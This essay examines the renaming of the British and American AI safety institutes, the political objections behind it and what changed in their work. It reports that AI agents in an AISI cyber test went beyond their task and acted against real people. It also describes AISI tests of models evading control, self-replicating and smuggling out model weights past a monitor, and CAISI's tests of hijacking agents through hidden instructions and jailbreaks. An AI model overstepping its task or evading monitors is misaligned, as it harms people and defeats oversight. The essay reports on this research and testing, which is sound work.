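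Reliability and safety mean different things to an engineer, but the sponsors had not changed the job much. The bill's stated purpose was American leadership in research on the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. DLA Piper (2024) reports that Lucas said the bill's funding matched the Safety Institute's for 2024 and refused to "hand over a blank check" for more. Eight Democrats and three Republicans co-sponsored the bill, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Rumman Chowdhury co-founded to test AI for social harms.

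The House committee approved the bill on September 11. Neither it nor the Senate bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so the institute had no statute under either name when the new administration took office.

### The censorship objection

Cruz set out this objection most fully in a letter to RAND dated September 13, 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He said that Biden officials had used vague talk of "harms" to press social media companies into removing posts, such as those about a laboratory origin for COVID-19, and were now using the same vocabulary for AI. Kamala Harris, then vice president, had defined AI risks to include "threats to humanity as a whole, as well as threats to individuals, communities" and institutions. NIST would write standards to address those risks, and companies would have to report how their models performed against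 what Cruz called NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards".

The argument is stronger than its tone suggests. A government can suppress an opinion without banning it. If a few models answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, and their makers tune them to an official list of harms, whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over what people read. The government did list such harms. The executive order mentioned discriminatory outputs, and NIST's 2024 guide to generative AI included misinformation and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases". Cruz later extended the charge to the institute's consortium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he described its work on "fairness" as groundwork for policing speech.

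Defenders of the Senate bill replied that the institute's guidelines and tests were voluntary, as Cantwell described them on the day of the vote. The order required the makers of the largest models to report test results, but did not require the models to pass. The history was less settled than Cruz implied. The phrase about a "widespread censorship campaign" at the start of the letter came from a dissent in a Supreme Court case where the majority ruled only that the people suing lacked standing. The tests the institute published that autumn did not cover bias or misinformation. The censorship objection therefore had some force against the order and NIST's broader guidance, but very little against what the institute tested.

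### The incumbents objection

Large companies sometimes want regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't. In *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, his opening statement at the Senate Commerce Committee's July 2024 meeting, Cruz described how this might work in AI. In his account, wealthy entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their own products, ask the government to save the world from them, and place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write the rules. They then applaud the resulting rules, which protect them from competition and drive innovation to China. Cruz called this regulatory capture, "a tale as old as time". Axios (2024) reported that Vance, then a senator, told a hearing the same month that AI regulation would entrench the big technology companies.

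Some evidence supported this view. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the Senate bill that week. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but voluntary standards tend to become more binding in practice because customers, insurers and courts start to treat them as the normal level of care.

But small companies supported the institute as well as large ones. It had no power to license or fine anyone, and the models it tested came from a few very rich companies, so a startup building an application would rarely have dealt with it. For these reasons, some people who opposed AI regulation wanted to keep the institute. In early 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the government needed to know whether frontier models could cause catastrophes "in the hands of determined malicious actors". Ball wanted the institute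 to have more money and a permanently nonregulatory role.

Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the new administration's turn away from safety as a "much-needed paradigm shift". If safety policy mainly served large companies, one might expect their lobbies to defend it. The Chamber represents many businesses besides AI developers, so its position is only weak evidence of what OpenAI or Microsoft wanted. Still, the incumbents objection seems much more persuasive as a warning about future licensing laws than as an account of a small testing office.

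### The donor-network objection

Cruz also argued that one philanthropic network had shaped the policy in several ways. RAND had helped draft the executive order, particularly the section on safety and security, and the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks. The foundation also funded the Horizon Institute, which placed AI staff in federal agencies. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, sat on Horizon's board and belonged to a trust that oversees Anthropic.

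Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so Cruz was wrong to call it "the charitable arm of these AI companies". But Moskovitz had also been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) recounts. So a donor with a stake in one AI company had paid for research that informed rules on all of them, and for some of the government staff who worked on such rules. It would be fair to question that arrangement in any industry, whatever the donor's motives.

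In November 2024 Cruz extended the charge to foreign influence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* describes his letter asking the attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Centre belonged to the institute's consortium, and NIST's draft guidance on misuse cited it several times.

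RAND's spokesperson had played down its part in the order, describing it as initial recommendations for some provisions, though Politico reported that RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser whom the Washington Examiner linked to the same donors, gave a fuller answer in 2026, saying that he had followed the ethics rules, had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and had entered government under a hiring law that both Biden and Trump used. The Examiner itself noted that donors often fund people who already agree with them. The financial links are well documented, but they don't show that anyone bought a policy or whether the tests were worth running.

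The donor objection is also hard to reconcile with the censorship objection. Effective altruists were notorious in AI circles for caring more about extinction than about offensive or unfair outputs, so an institute they had captured would have been unlikely to police misinformation. Cruz combined the two charges by describing the Centre as focused on "left-wing social policy", citing its inclusion of unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Many people on the left complained instead that this network paid too little attention to such issues.

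### The complaint from AI ethics

Researchers who study bias had attacked effective altruism's influence on AI well before Cruz did. Timnit Gebru, who with Joy Buolamwini had shown that facial recognition worked much worse for Black women, argued in Wired in 2022 that the movement was promoting a dangerous version of AI safety. During the Christiano dispute, critics of the American institute similarly argued that attention to a hypothetical catastrophe came at the expense of risks that people could already measure, including bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. The British institute drew similar criticism when it gave up work on bias in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that this could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", as quoted in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025).

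The Biden administration had tried to answer this complaint by broadening the meaning of "safety". In a speech in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for an older patient to lose health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. The same speech contained the broad definition that Cruz later quoted. Harris offered it to people who thought "safety" excluded their concerns, but Cruz read it as proof that the word could cover anything the government disliked. A narrower definition would have given Cruz less to quote, but it would have confirmed what the ethics researchers suspected.

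Civil rights had also become a sticking point in technology bills that were not about safety. In July 2024, Axios reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was responsible for removing AI-specific civil rights language from a privacy bill, and that the removal concerned Cantwell.

### From the revocation to the consortium agreement

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The revocation did not abolish the institute, because the Commerce Department had created it. The new administration was not uniformly hostile, either. Fortune (2025) reported that Howard Lutnick praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary.

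Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), records Vance's speech of February 11. He began by saying he would talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, which he treated as the theme of an earlier conference. He warned that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool for censorship. He later mentioned image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black, and said that when a large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask who benefits. The line most people remember is that the AI future will not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

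Vance allowed that some AI safety concerns remained. He also said the internet should be "a safe place", but that protecting a child from a predator was different from keeping an adult away from an opinion the government considers misinformation. His target was regulation, especially the European kind, and he used "safety" as shorthand for it. Sympathetic listeners understood him this way. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of "risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation, a phrase that combines the case against caution with the case against censorship.

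A week later, reporters learned that the administration was preparing to dismiss up to 500 people at NIST. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) connected the planned cuts to the speech and noted that nobody from the institute had been invited to Paris. But the cuts followed a government-wide rule aimed at probationary employees, meaning recent hires with little job protection, and most of the institute's staff were recent hires. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the same rule threatened the NIST staff who ran subsidies for American chip factories, whose work was not part of the dispute over AI safety. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

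In March, NIST introduced a new agreement for scientists who worked with the institute, according to a Wired report that Smith (2025) summarized in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of them, and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had encouraged them to identify discrimination in what models produce. This changed what NIST asked its partners to work on, but the accounts do not describe a ban on using the words. By April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners.

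Smith, who studies AI bias at Berkeley, objected that bias is something researchers measure. In one study, Smith and colleagues compared ChatGPT's responses to ten varieties of English. Its responses to varieties other than standard American and British English were 25 percent worse for demeaning content and 15 percent worse for condescension. In another study, models asked for pictures of financial analysts showed women in 16 percent of the images, although women make up 43.9 percent of American financial analysts.

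These are facts about the models, and removing a phrase from an agreement doesn't alter them. But measuring a model's output can't determine what the right number would be. Someone has to decide whether an image generator should match the present workforce, show men and women equally or do whatever the user asks, and Google got this badly wrong with Gemini. The administration's goal has the same difficulty, because a tester can't detect "ideological bias" without first deciding what a neutral answer is. When Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to buy only "objective" language models, Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* directed the censorship charge at the administration.

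### Did the word matter?

The attackers mostly did not target the word "safety", nor did they relent once it was gone, which suggests that the word had not drawn the attacks. On March 7, 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for two years of the institute's records. Its lawyer listed search terms including "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias". "Safety" appeared on the list only as part of the institute's name. In 2024, Cruz had likewise won an amendment against equity assessments but did not challenge the word "safety".

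Cruz's campaign also continued after the Commerce Department changed the institute's name in June 2025. That September he published a framework for AI legislation that put an overhaul of NIST's AI goals under the heading of free speech, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). He also kept accusing NIST, as MeriTalk reported, of threatening speech through a testing program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which had never had "safety" in its title.

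The dispute was therefore mainly about regulation and speech, and it would probably have happened even if the Commerce Department had left "safety" out of its institute's name in 2023. The executive order would still have covered civil rights, NIST would have listed bias as a risk, and Gemini would have generated the images of soldiers that drew criticism.

But the word did make it easier for the dispute to spread from one activity to another. Because Biden and Harris had used "safety" for everything from misinformation to extinction, someone who opposed government work on misinformation could condemn an office that tested for neither. Vance could dismiss the whole subject in a sentence, which would have been harder if it had been called "weapons testing". The institute's defenders quickly adjusted their arguments. In March 2025, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital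 role* (2025) defended it as a key to American leadership, on the grounds that untrustworthy products scare away customers.

Legislators also moved away from the word "safety". In 2024, Obernolte left it out of his proposed center's name but kept it in the center's purpose. In June 2026, he introduced a successor bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which described the purpose as the "research, development, and evaluation of artificial intelligence systems", without mentioning safety.

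## What changed in Britain when "safety" became "security"?

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vance's speech at the Paris summit. The institute (abbreviated AISI under both names) kept its chair and stayed in Kyle's department.

The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes several additions to the institute's work. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, to study AI-assisted crime and ways to stop abusers from making child sexual abuse images with AI. AISI would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. It would also draw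 on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity.

Only the criminal misuse team was clearly new. On February 24, Kyle (2025) sent Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, a letter explaining the change. He wrote in the present tense that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with the defence laboratory, suggesting that they were already working together. The intelligence services had been involved since 2023, when the director of GCHQ advised the taskforce that became the institute.

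### Two official claims

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In the same release, the government said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The 2023 founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's early priorities, so the stated priorities had changed.

Kyle's wording varied. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described an institute that already did no such work, whose scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In the letter to Onwurah, he used the future tense and said other programs in his department dealt with bias. In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

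The two claims are compatible if the first is about the institute's activity and the second about its mandate. None of the model tests that AISI published in the second half of 2024 covered bias, so the announcement probably interrupted little work. But "always" is wrong, because the institute had published its experiment on bias in career advice in February 2024. Kyle's phrase about deciding what counts as bias doesn't fairly describe that experiment either, since the researchers measured a gap in the model's answers and didn't say what anyone should do about it.

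A mandate also matters when it is not being used. Before February 2025, a new director who wanted to study discrimination could have cited the founding paper, but afterwards the director would have had to persuade a minister to reverse a public commitment.

### Why rename it?

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". By that account, the new name described work the institute was already doing. The tests of 2024 mostly support this, but only if "security" means national security and crime. Under the founding paper's definitions, the same work had always counted as safety.

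The timing suggests that Britain also wanted to reassure Washington. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* and Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* both noted that Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week. Parts of the Munich speech seem written for American listeners. Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access". His denial about freedom of speech is the most suggestive detail. The institute had never made free speech a priority, so it had no such work to give up, but American conservatives had spent months calling their own government's AI safety work censorship.

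Other parts of the speech don't fit this explanation. Kyle told the conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments must avoid it "at all costs", a warning unlikely to please someone who agreed with Vance. The government said it did not sign the Paris declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national safety, so it was asking for more on the subject. No published document settles what Kyle intended. A wish to please Washington may well explain the date and the sentence about free speech, but AISI's program had been narrowing since early 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

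Critics in Britain were more concerned about what the public would lose. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that many harms might now go unaddressed, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He told The Independent that inaction on such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

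Heidy Khlaaf raised a different objection in a statement for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine military uses of frontier models, which have security holes and can leak sensitive training data. But Khlaaf warned that superficial tests "under the banner of security" could give these models a "clean chit" before they were ready, and wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships. Kyle had announced one in the same press release, an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, although a separate government unit was responsible for it.

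### What grew and what shrank

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, three months after the renaming. It sets out six areas of risk and general work on measuring what models can do. Comparing it with the four testing priorities of November 2023 gives a fair idea of what changed.

| Subject | Priorities in November 2023 | Agenda in May 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
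| Bias and discrimination | Part of "societal impacts" | Not among the six areas | Shrank |
| Other effects on people and society | Part of "societal impacts" | Two areas, societal resilience and human influence | Continued |
| Crime such as fraud | No separate mention | Its own area | Grew |
| Cyberattacks | Part of "dual-use" capabilities | Its own area, with over 80 automated tests | Grew |
| Chemistry and biology | Part of "dual-use" capabilities | Its own area, with details withheld | Hard to judge from outside |
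| Loss of control | Its own priority | Its own area, plus research on solutions | Grew |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) expanded its cybersecurity work after the name change, but this was one of six areas, and it continued to study how AI affects people, including how well AI persuades them. In June 2026, for example, it published a test in five languages of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. Some press coverage got this wrong, including TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, which took the new name to mean that AISI would concentrate on cyber threats at the expense of societal impacts.

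The agenda also limits its choice of risks to those that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models would make notably worse, and that a government-backed research body is the right place to work on solving. The institute's interest in frontier models, which dates from 2023, therefore helps explain the exclusion of bias, as does Kyle's announcement.

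As part of the new work, the criminal misuse team tested whether AI models would help people commit crimes. AISI and its government partners wrote questions asking for such help, some openly criminal and some ambiguous. One asked how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Testers reworded or repeated the questions to build a large set, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. Many replies graded as substantial help would suggest that a developer had not trained its model well enough to refuse.

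Such a test measures whether a model complies, not how much a fraudster would gain from it. AISI acknowledged that its test also covered only text and single questions. It planned follow-up studies comparing what a model offers with what people can find by searching the internet. Still, fraud and child sexual abuse are harms that ordinary people suffer now. With the renaming, AISI stopped working on one present harm and took up others that fit more easily under "security", rather than retreating from present harms to hypothetical ones.

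Outsiders cannot see part of the work. The agenda omits the details of AISI's research on chemistry and biology, and Kyle said in Munich that the results of testing models from around the world would go to allies, not the public. The institute had already withheld the biology findings from its joint tests with the Americans in 2024. This secrecy makes Khlaaf's warning difficult to check. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, but nobody outside government can tell whether its advice to the armed forces is as blunt as its public findings.

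### Loss of control under a security label

Loss of control became a larger subject after Kyle renamed the institute, even though it need not involve a criminal or a hostile state.

From the beginning, Kyle in effect defined a security risk by how serious it was, not by whether an adversary caused it. In both the letter and the speech, he cited the first International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

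AISI's agenda followed the same approach. Its autonomous systems team was to study whether models could get around the measures meant to control them, and whether they were inclined to try. The team borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. It then built tests for the abilities a model would need at each step. One set of 50 tasks covered self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself across the internet. In one task, a model had to do a legitimate job while smuggling out the files that make up a trained AI model, without a second AI system noticing. These tests went further than those published in 2024, which had measured more general abilities.

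The agenda also gave more weight to solutions, as UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reported. Relevant work includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and control research, which tries to keep them from doing damage even if they behave otherwise. The first grant fund under the new name offered up to £200,000 per project and covered the oversight and control of AI systems as well as misuse, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

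A larger program, the Alignment Project, dealt only with misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks applicants how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt them. Apart from that phrase, the call could have come from a safety institute. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists the other funders, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The AI Security Institute (2026) reports that by February 2026 it had chosen 60 projects and total funding had reached £27 million. That is 45 percent of the institute's planned budget for a year, although other funders supplied part of the £27 million.

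In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public overview of its results, based on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. The report has whole chapters on loss of control and societal impacts, as well as on cyberattacks and safeguards. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 AISI study that drew on 25 interviews with experts, argues that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards.

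AISI then tracked the question in its own tests of unreleased models. Developers now commonly have one AI system monitor another, reading its actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and block anything harmful. This works only while the monitored system's behavior and reasoning reveal what it is doing. On December 2, 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The AI Security Institute's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that "alignment is not solved" and calls the subject a priority for the institute.

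By then AISI had dealt with its own incident. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume.

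This episode shows that choosing between "safety" and "security" settles little in practice. AISI was testing for misuse, a security subject, and got a small case of agents acting outside their operators' intentions, the central worry of people who talk about safety. The remedy was mostly ordinary computer security, and NCSC helped to put it in place, so a partnership that Kyle had promoted in the name of security helped to keep AI under control. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, the AI minister said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" this and similar incidents at AI companies.

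### Budget and staff

AISI did not initially get more money under its new name. The June 2025 spending review gave it £240 million over four years. In October, the science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) broke this down as £60 million a year from 2026–27, compared with £66 million in 2025–26, and described it as enough "to maintain current operations". The budget would fall by 9 percent in the first year and then stay flat, so inflation would erode it. DSIT's overall research budget was due to grow in real terms over the same period.

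A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October 2026, for testing, research and technical standards. If all of it falls within the same four years, the average budget rises by half, to £90 million a year. The announcement came twenty months after the renaming but only two months after AISI's incident report, and followed similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. Rapid progress in AI and a run of alarming events seem to explain the increase much better than the new name does.

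The same package put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats, so a second body will work on a subject central to AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, up to twice the government's contribution. Khlaaf's point about insulation from industry applies at least as well to this lab as to AISI.

AISI kept more staff than its early budget might suggest. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT said AISI's technical staff had grown during the year to over 100. The Star reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The pace of testing was steady, with 16 models evaluated by November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025.

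The institute's staff and partnerships also show continuity with the safety era. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, lists nine AISI employees in its secretariat. In May 2026 the institute signed an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, which has "safety" in its name.

### Access, law and influence in late 2026

AISI has become more influential without gaining any power over companies. By DSIT's account, it has access agreements with the major frontier developers, and it signed further research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. All of this is voluntary. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reviewed the arrangement in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, praises AISI's expertise but points out that cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.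 Cooperation also does not oblige a company to disclose incidents, or to act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from its own. The committee listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models or halt their deployment.

AISI's legal position is also weak. Because it began as part of a government department, ministers could rename it in 2025 without passing a law, and they could move or close it the same way. In July 2026 the government abolished its parent department, DSIT. The UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* records that it split DSIT's responsibilities among the business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works from the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister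 appointed*. That autumn the AI Security Institute's home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT.

AISI kept the government's attention after the reorganization. On November 29, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior members of Parliament (transcribed in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed how uncertain they were. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that they also told Burnham current safety methods have "significant limitations".

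Burnham responded by making human control of AI the first principle of Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that the aim is an international agreement on "AI safety" and that AISI is to publish details of possible standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham was thus using the word that Kyle had removed from the institute's name, and applying it to loss of human control, the risk least related to crime or hostile states.

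Burnham only asked companies to be transparent, though, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether companies would cooperate. Burnham answered that some people in the industry were calling for intervention. In early December 2026, AISI could still test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed.

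## What changed in the United States when "safety" left the name?

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

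This complaint, like Senator Cruz's charge of censorship in 2024, applied more to the Biden administration's wider AI policy than to the institute, which had no power to regulate. In the same statement, Lutnick made national security the center's main subject, as it had largely been since 2024. CAISI stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee a week later.

### The new mandate

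Lutnick asked CAISI to sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. He asked it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had named the same subjects and autonomy, which Lutnick left out.

Focusing on "demonstrable" risks addresses the earlier worry that NIST would have to measure hypothetical dangers. But it is a poor criterion for choosing tests, because testing is often how people find out whether a risk is demonstrable. For example, the risk of a model hacking was hypothetical until someone had a model try to break into a practice system.

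Several of CAISI's tasks concerned foreign rivals. It would compare American AI systems with those of "adversary" countries, track the adoption of foreign ones, and examine adversaries' systems for security flaws, "malign foreign influence" and backdoors, which are hidden functions that someone could trigger later. Its tasks abroad seem closer to trade negotiation than to laboratory testing. It was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

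CAISI also became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. This could spare a company from dealing separately with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Lutnick's statement doesn't mention universities or civil society groups, which had joined companies in the institute's consortium in 2024.

No single document had set out the old mandate, so the comparison below draws on Biden's executive order and memorandum, the consortium's working groups and the institute's own statements. It also uses Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, which reports that the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had emphasized reducing models' risks and marking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it (watermarking).

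| Task | Before June 2025 | Lutnick's statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing companies' models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | In the October 2024 memorandum | The main "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Work with other agencies | A taskforce on national security testing | The same kind of work, now naming the intelligence agencies | Kept |
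| Guidance for developers | Misuse, red-teaming and other risks | Security | Narrowed |
| Autonomy | In the October 2024 memorandum | No mention | Dropped |
| Watermarking | An early priority | No mention | Dropped |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with allied countries | Resistance to foreign regulation, dominance of standards | Replaced on paper |
| Adversaries' AI systems | No comparable task | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and influence | Added |
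| Contact with industry | One part of a broad consortium | The main contact point in government | Expanded |

The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name. But the work that Lutnick dropped was a fairly small part of what the institute had published, and the additions changed its mandate more. The institute had mainly assessed how dangerous models were, and now it also had to assess which country's models were better.

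President Trump's administration expanded on the second question seven weeks later. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump's statement that maintaining "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. The plan directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, lists the related task of working with the Energy Department and the National Security Council to assess what foreign frontier projects mean for national security.

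Other tasks in the plan would have suited the old institute. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models with their developers, and to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and tools that would help teams responding to hacking incidents take AI into account. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists the section on frontier evaluations first among the plan's promising recommendations. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, approved of the section's warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Although the plan was about winning a race, it also supported people who wanted the government to look for dangerous capabilities.

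### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its best-known evaluation, of the Chinese company DeepSeek, on September 30, 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model had startled the technology industry in January by performing well at a low training cost. The company releases its models' weights, the files that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. American officials were already testing Chinese models on politics. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported in July that the State and Commerce departments had a standard set of questions in Chinese and English for measuring how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions.

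NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some private. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more than V3.1.

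CAISI also compared costs on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.

The security tests produced larger differences. In one, CAISI tried to hijack AI agents, which read emails, websites or computer code to do their work. An attacker can hide an instruction in that material, such as an order to send out the user's passwords, and CAISI measured how often the agents followed such instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. CAISI calls agent hijacking a key area of focus, and had started working on it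 under its old name.

Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one absolute figure for how often the attacks worked, which a ratio like this does not show. In one set of tests, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts, and the leading American model produced them in none.

CAISI then made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 answered 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The political test had 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

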